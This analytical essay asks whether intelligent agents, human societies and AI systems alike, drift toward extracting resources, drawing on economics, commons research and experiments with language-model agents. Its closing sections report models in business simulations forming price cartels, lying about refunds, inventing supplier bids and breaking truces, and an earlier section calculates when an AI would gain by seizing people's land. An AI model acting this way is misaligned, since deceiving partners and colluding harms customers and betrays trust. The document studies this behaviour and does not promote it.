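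An allocation can be efficient in this sense even if the weak do badly. Suppose there are 100 fish, and each of three people can eat at most 40. The strongest takes 40, the next takes 40 and the weakest gets 20. If the strongest could use any number of fish, he would take all 100. That would also be efficient, because no one else could get a fish unless he lost one. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that the strongest agent gets everything when consumption has no limits. They consider that case uninteresting, but it is the most important one for this dispute. The weakest person eats only because the other two reach a limit, so he could live beside an agent that is satisfied at some level but not beside an extractive maximiser.

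Rubinstein meant the model partly as a criticism of how economists teach. When he presents it, he asks the audience to imagine the first lecture of an economics course at the "University of the Jungle". Economists praise markets for producing efficient outcomes, but the jungle produces them too. In one example, merchants buy houses from a chief who wants only gold, and the richest merchant gets first choice, just as the strongest person does in the jungle. Whether either outcome is acceptable depends on how people got their gold or their strength.

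The jungle's efficiency is also fragile. In *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) find that slightly weaker assumptions allow other equilibria, which they trace to the rule that a stronger agent takes from only one weaker agent at a time. Piccione adds that production makes waste more likely. The strongest agent may meet its needs in a way that ruins things for everyone else, because it doesn't count their losses. It might burn a forest to cook its dinner when a small stove would have done. A powerful agent with limited wants is therefore not safe to live with if it is careless about how it meets them.

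### Would a stronger AI trade with people?

Some people expect very capable AI systems to trade with humans even if the systems are better at everything. They rely on the idea of *comparative advantage*, which economists use to explain why a rich country gains by trading with a poor one. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machine parts or cook 20 meals, while a person can make one part or cook two meals. The AI gives up five parts for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a part. If they trade one part for one meal, the person can spend an hour cooking and get two parts instead of one, and the AI gives up one part per meal instead of five, so both gain even though the AI is far better at both jobs.

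The arithmetic is correct, but the person may still not earn enough to live on. If the AI learned to cook a meal by giving up only 0.6 parts, it would never trade more than that for one. An hour of the person's work would then earn at most 1.2 parts. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work of many was worth less than their feed.

Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides keep what they own. It compares trading with not trading, but a strong agent also has the option of taking. The person's labour may be valuable to the AI, but the land, water and electricity that keep the person alive may be worth more. Labour can be seized too, as Rubinstein points out with the example of slavery.

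Suppose an AI earns £10 million a year by trading with a town. If it seized the town's land and filled it with computers, it would lose the trade but earn £40 million a year. Its discount rate is 5 per cent, so the trade is worth £200 million today and the land is worth £800 million before subtracting the cost of seizing it.

| Cost of seizing the land | Value of trading | Value of seizing |
|---|---|---|
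| £700 million | £200 million | £100 million |
| £600 million | £200 million | £200 million |
| £100 million | £200 million | £700 million |

The balance tips at £600 million. In general, if trading earns *g* a year, the seized land earns *s* and the discount rate is *d*, then seizing pays when its cost is below

(*s* − *g*)/*d*

The trade is worth the same £200 million in every row, so the gains from it protect the town only when force is expensive.

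Patience protected the lake, but it makes things worse for the town, because the AI bears the cost of seizing the land now and earns the income later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, seizing the land pays only if it costs less than £300 million, and a more patient AI would pay more. Patience protects the town if the AI can only loot it once. Suppose the AI could carry off £150 million of goods at no cost, but the town would never trade with it again. At 5 per cent, the trade is worth £200 million, so the AI should keep trading. At 10 per cent, the trade is worth only £100 million, so it should loot.

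Rivals can also make trading less valuable. Say there is a 5 per cent chance each year that another AI will seize the town first. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, trading is then worth only £100 million. If the trading AI could seize the land and hold it securely, doing so would pay at any cost below £700 million. An AI that would otherwise trade might therefore attack because it expects another to do so.

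### Giving AI systems something to lose

If the choice between trading and taking depends on how much an agent expects to gain from each, people may be able to change those gains. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue. These rights are meant to make peaceful trade more valuable to AI systems, and the proposal doesn't require the systems to be conscious or to deserve rights.

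Suppose that in the town example, secure contracts raise the AI's earnings from trade to £25 million a year. Seizing the land would then earn it only £15 million a year more than trading, a gain worth £300 million. If a court would also confiscate £100 million of the AI's property, the attack would pay only if force cost less than £200 million, compared with £600 million before.

Rights would also lengthen the AI's time horizon. Like a ruler who expects to be overthrown next month, an AI has little reason to give up anything now for future trade if people can delete it at any time and take its earnings.

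But an AI could also use its property to buy computers, allies or weapons, which would lower the cost of force. If £100 million of property reduced the cost of seizing the town from £700 million to £150 million, the AI would attack despite the risk of losing that property. A court can confiscate property only from an owner it can overpower, so legal rights would work best for AI systems that are still too weak to resist a court.

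Olson's account of how democracies begin suggests that a balance of power might keep a court strong enough. After the English civil wars, he argues, no group could defeat all the others, so their leaders accepted a parliament, independent judges and a bill of rights as protection against one another. Several AI systems of similar strength might have the same reason to support courts. But the English settlement at first gave the vote to only a small part of the population, and AI systems could likewise agree to protect only one another's property.

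## Have human economies converged on extraction?

We can use models to work out when people would gain by taking from others, but we need history to find out how often they have done so when they stood to gain. If extraction is an attractor for human societies, those that began in different ways should have become extractive, and attempts at reform should usually have failed.

Human societies are not independent trials, however. Their members are all human, so a shared habit, such as competing for status, may reveal more about people than about intelligent agents in general. Societies also copy and conquer one another. If an empire imposes the same land law on ten colonies, they count as something closer to one independent case than to ten.

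But because Swiss villagers and colonial tax collectors had the same kind of brain, a difference in intelligence can't be the reason if one group limited what it took and the other didn't.

### How much elites took

Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, estimated how close 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to India in 1947, came to the greatest inequality they could sustain. In a very poor society an elite can't take much, because most people have barely enough to live on. Suppose 100 people each need 10 units of income to survive and together produce 1,050. If 99 of them get the bare minimum, the last person gets 60. If production rises to 2,000, that person can get 1,010.

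The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 100 when one person has everything. In the example it rises from 4.7 to 49.5. When the elite is tiny, the highest Gini a society can sustain is

100 × (*a* − 1)/*a*

where *a* is the average income divided by the minimum a person needs. Milanovic and his co-authors divide the actual Gini by this ceiling to get what they call the extraction ratio. It averaged 77 per cent in the 28 societies, compared with 44 per cent in the countries that now occupy roughly the same territories.

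From these figures, heavy extraction appears to have been normal in the past and to have declined since, but most of the fall in the ratio came from economic growth and not from a more equal division of income. The average Gini fell only from 46 to 41. The modern countries are so much richer that their ceiling averages 94, so even an unchanged Gini of 46 would be only 49 per cent of it.

The ratio also counts all inequality as extraction. A merchant who got rich by shipping grain raises it as much as a landlord who seized the fields. The data are rough too. Many come from tables that list a society's classes with an estimated average income for each, and the table for China in 1880 has only three classes.

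Even so, the ratios differ too much to suggest that every society settled at the same level. They range from 48 per cent in Java in 1924 to 113 per cent in Mughal India. (A figure above 100 means either that the estimates are wrong or that some people were temporarily living below the minimum.) In England and Wales the ratio fell from 69 per cent in 1290 to 55 per cent in 1759, then rose to 61 per cent by 1801. Milanovic and colleagues mention that the risk of rebellion and the cost of policing can limit how much an elite extracts. The observations in their sample are also not all independent, since four of the 28 are of England and Wales and another four are of places that Britain ruled.

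### Villages that limited themselves

Some communities have shared a resource for centuries without running it down. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Ostrom (1990) looked for what these communities have in common. She studied *common-pool resources*, which are stocks that many people can draw on and that each user's take reduces. In models of overuse, such as those with several fleets on one lake, these stocks shrink.

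One of her cases is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people studied by the anthropologist Robert Netting. Families own their fields but share the summer mountain pastures. A rule from 1517 forbids anyone from sending up more cows than they can feed through the winter. Cheating is hard to hide because herders look after all the cows together and the village already counts them to work out each family's share of the cheese. The official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine. Overgrazing has not been a problem, and the land has stayed productive for centuries.

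Japanese villages managed about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common between 1600 and 1867, according to the political scientist Margaret McKean. In one village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder on a set day. They started when the temple bell rang, then divided the grass into equal bundles and drew lots for them. Many villages hired "detectives" to patrol the commons on horseback. McKean had found no Japanese commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons.

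Nothing in these accounts suggests the villagers wanted less than other people. Villages would hardly have paid for mounted patrols if nobody had been tempted to cheat. A detective who caught a minor offender could demand cash and saké. Families expected their children to inherit the land, which gave them a reason to look after it, but each family could still have gained by grazing one more cow. Ostrom argues that people keep to such limits as long as they see that the limits work and that others keep to them. Shared norms and concern for reputation weren't enough in her cases, since every community that lasted also put effort into monitoring and punishment.

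Good rules can make monitoring easy. Where farmers take turns to irrigate, the next farmer is waiting and will notice if the one before takes too long. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, rotate the fishing sites, so whoever has a good site that day will watch for intruders.

Ostrom's long-lasting cases, however, are mountain pastures, forests and irrigation systems. Her chapter on failures and fragile institutions covers several fisheries, including two in Turkey, one in Sri Lanka and others in Nova Scotia. She also mentions the Georges Bank off New England, where by 1989 overfishing had cut catches of cod, flounder and haddock to a quarter of their 1960s level. In *Reformulating the Commons*, she objects that the conventional theory predicts failure everywhere, when some communities succeed for long periods and others let their forests and fisheries decline.

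### Testing the eight principles

Ostrom identified eight principles shared by the long-lasting commons she studied, but she called the list speculative. She had chosen these cases "because they have endured while others have failed", so they can't show on their own which of their features helped them survive. That would require checking whether the commons that failed had the same features.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies and found 77 cases they could code, including many failures. They split three of the principles in two, giving 11 conditions. The table shows how many communities managed their resource successfully with and without each condition.

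| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
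| 4. Someone monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

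Every condition was associated with a higher chance of success, and all the associations except the last were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The numbers differ from row to row because many accounts didn't mention every condition. For the same reason, Cox and his co-authors tested the conditions one at a time, so the table can't show how many a community needs.

Including failures makes this a much better test than Ostrom's original list. It doesn't remove the selection problem, though, because a commons that collapsed before anyone described it can't appear in the table. About half of the cases were successes, but that share depends on which commons researchers chose to study, so it can't be used to estimate how often commons succeed. A researcher who knows that a commons failed may also be more likely to describe its rules as unclear.

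Cause and effect can run in either direction. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without, and concluded that villagers hire guards when their forest is already in trouble. Cox and colleagues also report that some critics find the principles too rigid. Herding groups in the African Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, and villagers in one Zimbabwean district prefer to spend time reaching agreement rather than imposing penalties.

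### Institutions that keep themselves going

Extractive rules across a whole country may be much harder to change than grazing rules that a village can change at a meeting. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call institutions *extractive* if they let a small group take income from everyone else, as forced labour does. *Inclusive* institutions, such as a court that will rule against a minister, protect most people's property and let newcomers compete.

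In their account, extractive institutions last because the people who benefit have the money and power to defend them. Replacing the rulers may not end the extraction. A colonial government might make farmers sell their cocoa to a state board at half the world price. After independence, the new government could let the farmers sell freely or keep the other half for itself, and it may need the money to stay in office. Inclusive institutions last because many people would lose if a ruler started seizing property, and those people have the means to resist.

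An example shows how both kinds can be stable. A king wants to confiscate one merchant's goods, and the others can protest by withholding their taxes. If at least 60 per cent of them do, the king backs down. If fewer do, he punishes the protesters. Every merchant would like to stop the king, but each will protest only if he expects at least 60 per cent to join. Suppose the merchants expect the same turnout as last time. If it was 80 per cent, they will all protest, and the king will learn to leave them alone. If it was only 40 per cent, none will protest, and the king can confiscate whatever he wants.

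The merchants and the king are the same in both cases, but their history is different. Extraction and security are both attractors here, so only a large disturbance could move the merchants from one to the other.

The best-known evidence that institutions persist in this way comes from a 2001 paper by Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson. Comparing today's institutions with today's incomes can't show which causes which, because rich countries can also afford better courts. So the three economists looked for something that shaped institutions long ago, and chose the death rates of early European settlers. Where settlers were likely to die, few Europeans stayed, and the colonisers tended to set up extractive institutions that outlasted independence. If those death rates affect today's incomes only through institutions, economists can use them to estimate how much institutions affect incomes.

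The death rates are disputed. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, points out that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample have death rates borrowed from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. The figures also mix labourers, bishops and soldiers, including many soldiers on campaign, which he argues favours the paper's hypothesis. When he allows for these problems, the link between settler deaths and insecure property is no longer robust, and the estimates based on it become unreliable.

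In a reply with the same title, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) object that Albouy drops all the data from Latin America and much of it from Africa, almost 60 per cent of their sample, despite plenty of information about European deaths there. They also say he classifies campaigns inconsistently, and that modest corrections undermine his results. An earlier version of the reply, *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, concedes that a few very high death rates could distort the results, but reports that limiting their influence makes no substantive difference.

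The three economists won the Nobel prize in 2024, and the argument started again. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, reports a colleague's view that the data fit other theories as well, though the blogger hadn't looked into it himself. Alternatives are easy to think of. Settlers may have brought schooling and trading links as well as laws, and the diseases that killed them may still be making people poor. It remains plausible that countries differ because there are two self-sustaining kinds of institution, but the settler data are weak evidence for this.

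### Is the pursuit of gain recent?

If people have pursued the largest possible gain only in modern times, extractive maximisation can hardly be the natural result of human intelligence. Karl Polanyi argued in 1944 that self-regulating markets are a recent invention, and that in earlier societies economic life was part of wider social obligations. David Graeber argued in 2011 that credit, gifts and redistribution mattered more than markets for most of history. In a 2021 book, he and the archaeologist David Wengrow described societies that moved back and forth between hierarchy and equality, sometimes with the seasons. Deirdre McCloskey, one of the economic historians Sebastian follows, answers that markets are ancient and common. Showing that ancient traders chose consistently would not settle the matter, since any behaviour counts as maximising something.

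The age of markets matters less to the dispute about extraction than either side might think. Selling a jug at a profit isn't extraction, and an emperor can take half of every harvest without a market. So ancient markets don't show that extraction is ancient, and societies without markets may still have been extractive.

Sebastian concedes that Polanyi overstated his case, but he cites McCloskey and Joel Mokyr to support his own claim that extraction depends on particular institutions. Both trace modern growth to new norms, but they are explaining innovation, a way of producing more. McCloskey explicitly rejects the view that Europe grew rich through exploitation and empire. Their accounts of why innovation took off in the last few centuries can't show that extraction began then.

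Estimates of early inequality suggest that heavy extraction long predates factories and modern finance. Byzantium had an extraction ratio of 94 per cent in about the year 1000. That figure includes honest fortunes as well as plunder, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that elites learned under industrial capitalism to take as much as they could.

Sebastian also makes a narrower claim that may seem safer, which is that treating resource use, output and territory as measures of progress is recent. He cites older traditions that imagined the highest minds quite differently. Buddhists sought release from craving, and Neoplatonists sought a contemplative return to unity. These examples show that people can admire something other than expansion, but they are much weaker evidence of how people behaved. Byzantine theologians drew heavily on Neoplatonism, and their society was still almost as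 unequal as it could be. Pride in expansion isn't recent, since Rome held triumphs for generals who conquered new territory.

His claim is more convincing for extraction that runs down a stock. Modern industry can empty a fishing ground or a coal seam far faster than any medieval lord could. But this is partly because of better technology, and a community can overuse a resource without treating growth as a measure of progress.

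### Who could punish whom

The people in Ostrom's lasting cases did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or knowledge. A Törbel farmer's neighbours could fine him for having too many cows, and he could vote on the village's rules. This rough equality may help explain why the limits held, but her cases can't prove it because they include no very unequal communities for comparison.

The later cases suggest that it matters who controls the monitors. Two forests in Nepal had paid guards. In Jylachitti, local households hired, paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulikhel, the authorities paid the guards and banned villagers from collecting even the leaves and fallen twigs they had always gathered. People ignored the rules, and overcutting was becoming a problem. At Chilika Lake in India, traditional fishing communities had no quick way to resolve disputes with newcomers who started fishing there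 in the 1990s. The conflict turned violent in 1999, and four people were shot.

Conquest is an extreme case of unequal power. The four societies with extraction ratios at or above 100 per cent were Mughal India, New Spain, the Maghreb and Kenya, all of which Milanovic and his co-authors class as colonies. But the lowest ratio in the sample was also in a colony, Java under the Dutch in 1924. Power over people who can't resist makes heavy extraction possible but not certain.

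Even the successful villages mostly restrained themselves for the benefit of their own members. Under articles Törbel adopted in 1483, an outsider who bought land there gained no right to the common pasture or forest. Excluding outsiders helped protect the grass, but it also means the villagers' fairness to one another is poor evidence of how they would have treated strangers.

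## What do trained AI systems do when they could take more?

Human history is weak evidence of how AI systems will behave, because people inherited their appetites from ancestors who had to survive and reproduce, while AI systems get their habits from training. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, bases his essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) on this difference. He argues that drives to survive and acquire come from biological evolution, and that machine learning doesn't produce them by default.

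### What training selects for

According to Drexler, every trait an animal has exists because it helped the animal's ancestors reproduce or came along with a trait that did. An animal that couldn't keep itself alive passed on nothing. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors on tasks such as predicting text or following instructions. Researchers then keep the designs, training methods and data that produce useful systems. The system's own survival doesn't count towards its score at any stage. Developers can copy a model or start it up only when they need it, so it can be useful without protecting itself.

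Drexler thinks this produces *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one. He accepts that Bostrom's argument about resources applies to agents that pursue final goals, but denies that a capable system must be one. A system can draw up an excellent plan for a dam without trying to get the dam built. For large projects, he suggests having some AI systems draft plans, people choose among those plans, and other systems carry out the work with limited authority and budget.

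Drexler lists his exceptions in a note. Systems may learn to pursue goals through reinforcement learning in an environment, or by imitating human text, which is full of people seeking money and power. Developers may also build systems that keep a goal over time, and AI or corporate entities may maximise profit. He calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that people could change.

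These exceptions cover much of what the industry does. Companies train language models on human text, often add reinforcement learning, and sell the results for profit. Drexler says his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he has to show only that some designs don't. That is a fair reply to the claim that extraction is inevitable, but we can't infer much from it about the systems companies actually build.

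A system that takes more than its share might be gathering resources for later use, pursuing a narrow task that happens to reward taking, or imitating a pattern from human writing or its own earlier moves. Experiments can sometimes tell these explanations apart. An agent that is gathering resources should avoid actions that leave it with less. An agent pursuing a task should stop taking more once doing so no longer helps. An imitator might carry on even when taking more lowers both its score and its supplies.

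### Five models on one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models share a resource, using a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of one model play fishermen on a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every fisherman privately decides how much to catch. They then see and discuss one another's catches, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. A run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a polluted river. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation.

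When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tonnes a month without shrinking the stock. That is 10 tonnes for each fisherman, or 120 over the year. If each takes 11 tonnes instead, just a tenth more, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 90, then 70, then 30, and the group empties the lake in the fourth month. By then each fisherman has caught 39 tonnes in total.

Most of the 15 models did even worse. The table shows some of the results, with the three scenarios combined.

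| Model | Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 15 | 20.0 |

An average of 20 means the agents used up everything in the first month. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones.

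An agent that was good at gathering resources wouldn't settle for 20 tonnes when it could have 120. It might have a selfish reason to overfish if it expected the others to overfish too, as in the models of countries sharing a fishery. But Piatti and colleagues think most of the failures happened because the AI models didn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. Their main evidence is that adding a sentence about what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last much longer.

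The agents learn from that sentence that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). They therefore get the result of the calculation as well as a reminder to think about everyone's behaviour. The improvement shows that they were willing to hold back, but not whether they had been missing the result or the reminder.

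Agents also overused the resource 21 per cent less when they could talk, and most of what they said was negotiation. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents tended to keep the resource going for longer.

In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to establish fair catches before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource lasted the full year in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8 without the newcomer. In one run, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less. The newcomer was another copy of the same model, so changing the instructions was enough to make a restrained agent greedy.

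### Letting the agents write the laws

GovSim's agents can complain about overfishing, but they can't fine anyone for it, as the farmers of Törbel did. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version in which they can. Five agents fish and discuss possible rules, then write the rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can punish large catches, move resources from one agent to another, or expel a member. In the easiest setting, there is enough for all five agents. In the next, there is just enough, and in the hardest, fishing can't support all five.

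The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but voted them down. More time to reason helped somewhat, as did starting with a stocked treasury. In some cases, the agents sacrificed both their companions and themselves while expressing ethical concerns. The researchers could make them more or less inclined to make these sacrifices.

A group can fail like this without anyone being greedy. An agent might vote against an expulsion law because it fears being expelled itself or because it doesn't want to harm a companion. Agents that sacrifice themselves are not trying to maximise their own catch.

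*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of a shared energy supply, treats overuse by language-model agents as a failure of coordination. It compares what the agents use with what a single planner could sustain, which is how economists measure overfishing by several fleets. It also reviews earlier experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice. More capable models may therefore still overuse a shared resource.

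*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all of GovSim's agents have the same role and the same right to harvest. GovSim therefore provides little evidence about the situation people worry about most, in which one agent can take everything left in the pool and the others have no way to respond.

### Models that reason before they choose

Since late 2024, developers have sold *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. If intelligence leads to extraction, these models might take more. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that many did.

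In one of Li and Shirado's games, four players each choose whether to put their points into a pot. The pot doubles and all four share it equally, so a player gets back only half of each point they put in. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it was made to reason in 15 steps first. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies.

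| Company | Ordinary model: contributed in 100 trials | Reasoning model: contributed in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning models that kept their points had found the right answer for a selfish player who plays once. But reasoning doesn't supply the selfishness. In one trial, the steps GPT-4o wrote for itself included protecting its self-interest, an aim it didn't deduce from the rules. Claude contributed 93 times out of 100 even when it reasoned at length, while DeepSeek's ordinary model mostly kept its points without extra reasoning. The differences between companies suggest that training affects these choices at least as much as reasoning does.

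OpenAI's o1, one of the less cooperative models, was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly. It did so in 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from helping others, directly and indirectly, but doesn't set out to attack them.

In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Extortionate strategies show the same pattern. However, the researchers told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that they would play ten rounds, so a model had less reason to build a cooperative relationship.

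In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. Each copy could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without that option. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among its members. The instructions gave the agents no goal. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people had in a similar earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 per cent of cases.

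These results don't support the paper's title as well as they seem to. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran another reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort:

| Reasoning effort | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Agents that reasoned more were more generous but earned less. At the highest reasoning setting, they earned less than the 40 tokens each they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment can push payoffs that low, because each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. Results at the highest setting varied widely, so the upward trend in contributions could be partly due to chance. These experiments used models from early 2025 or before, so they are a poor guide to how current reasoning models would play.

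### A number that kept growing

Researchers have also tested whether language models can stop when they have enough. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) had two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, act as homeostatic agents, which try to keep quantities near their targets. Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity, but with two independent quantities, both sometimes pushed one far beyond its target.

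In the worst example, GPT-4o mini had to keep each quantity near a target of 100. It earned one point for every unit it consumed. Once a quantity was more than 10 units too high, the model lost ten points at every step for each unit above the target. From about step 31, it consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing by five with a few interruptions. By step 98, it was consuming 320 units at a time, and the quantity was 10,657 units above its target. At that step, the model earned 320 points for consumption and lost more than 106,000 for exceeding the target.

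Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that this resembles a runaway optimiser, and suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when they are unsure what to do. But a model maximising its points would have stopped. Their simpler suggestion is that the models continue the pattern of their own recent moves. That fits this run better, because consumption rose by five units at a time. In another run, the same model chose "0, 5" repeatedly.

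Another task offered diminishing rewards for two goals. Claude 3.5 Haiku initially divided its effort between them, then put all ten units into the first goal at almost every step. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, putting another ten units into the neglected goal would have earned about 6.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the favoured one, and the imbalance was reducing its score by 460 points a step. A hint about the need for balance improved the results but didn't prevent every failure.

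When managing a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested so much that regrowth suffered, while GPT-4o mini let the stock recover fully and then took too little. A general tendency to take more can't explain both mistakes.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each task ten times per model and searched the records by hand for patterns. They published examples of failures but no overall failure rate, so their results show that these failures can happen but not how often. A system that only imitates its earlier actions can still do the same damage as one that tries to take as much as possible. For example, if a system controlling a water pump kept repeating its last increase in pumping, it would empty the well even though it had no use for the water.

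### Rewarded for winning customers

Drexler's exceptions include the pursuit of profit. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win customers. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning version. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

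The most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. For Llama, the same training reduced the share from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Harmful content rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but often only slightly. For example, the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. These increases happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful.

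Greater dishonesty doesn't seem to have brought greater success in every case. One round of training raised Qwen's rate of misrepresenting products from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but the trained model beat the original in only 50.08 per cent of contests. Training worked better for Llama. El and Zou found that real people shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases.

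Nothing in this experiment suggests that the models were seeking resources. They kept none of the proceeds, and the products weren't actually for sale to the simulated customers. Training made certain ways of writing more common because audiences chose them. This is close to Drexler's greatest worry, that systems selected to please people will become very good at giving people what they appear to want, even when it harms them.

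Training can also reward restraint. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes simulated markets in which firms undercut one another until the market collapses, or a fraudulent seller uses many false identities. Larger models didn't reliably behave better or worse than smaller ones. The researchers trained a fairly small model to steady prices and detect fraud, and it outscored every leading model they tested on a measure combining stability, honesty, welfare and profit. The trained firm's steadiness also helped its competitors. The researchers designed both the measure and the training, so the high score is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the result shows that how agents behave in a market depends partly on what their developers reward.

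### A year of selling drinks

The most recent results come from simulated businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, introduced *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test whether a model could stay coherent through a long series of simple tasks. The model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. The paper noted that this involves acquiring capital, an ability that could be put to good or bad use. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the model. The main score is an average over five runs. In another version, called the Arena, several models run competing machines.

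In February 2026, Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, and had formed a price cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs found similar conduct in the next two Claude models it tested. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published in May, reports that the three models had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but it did none of the rest and earned less.

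The improvement didn't last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had told a supplier about a cheaper quote that didn't exist and had planned to turn a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Its methods didn't give it an advantage in the Arena, where it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

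A later contest set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The models ran simulated vending machines on the same busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, a record for the test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented bids from suppliers. It also broke truces with its competitors and ignored refund requests.

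GPT-5.6 Sol behaved no better. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which the models were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

A seller could profit by breaking a price agreement by just one cent. Suppose 300 customers a day always buy from the cheapest machine, and split equally when prices are the same. At $2.15, the three sellers each sell 100 bottles and make a $65 profit. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 300 bottles and makes $192, while the others make nothing. The others can then cut their prices too, until nobody makes a profit. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation harms outsiders, because customers pay more if the sellers keep their agreement.

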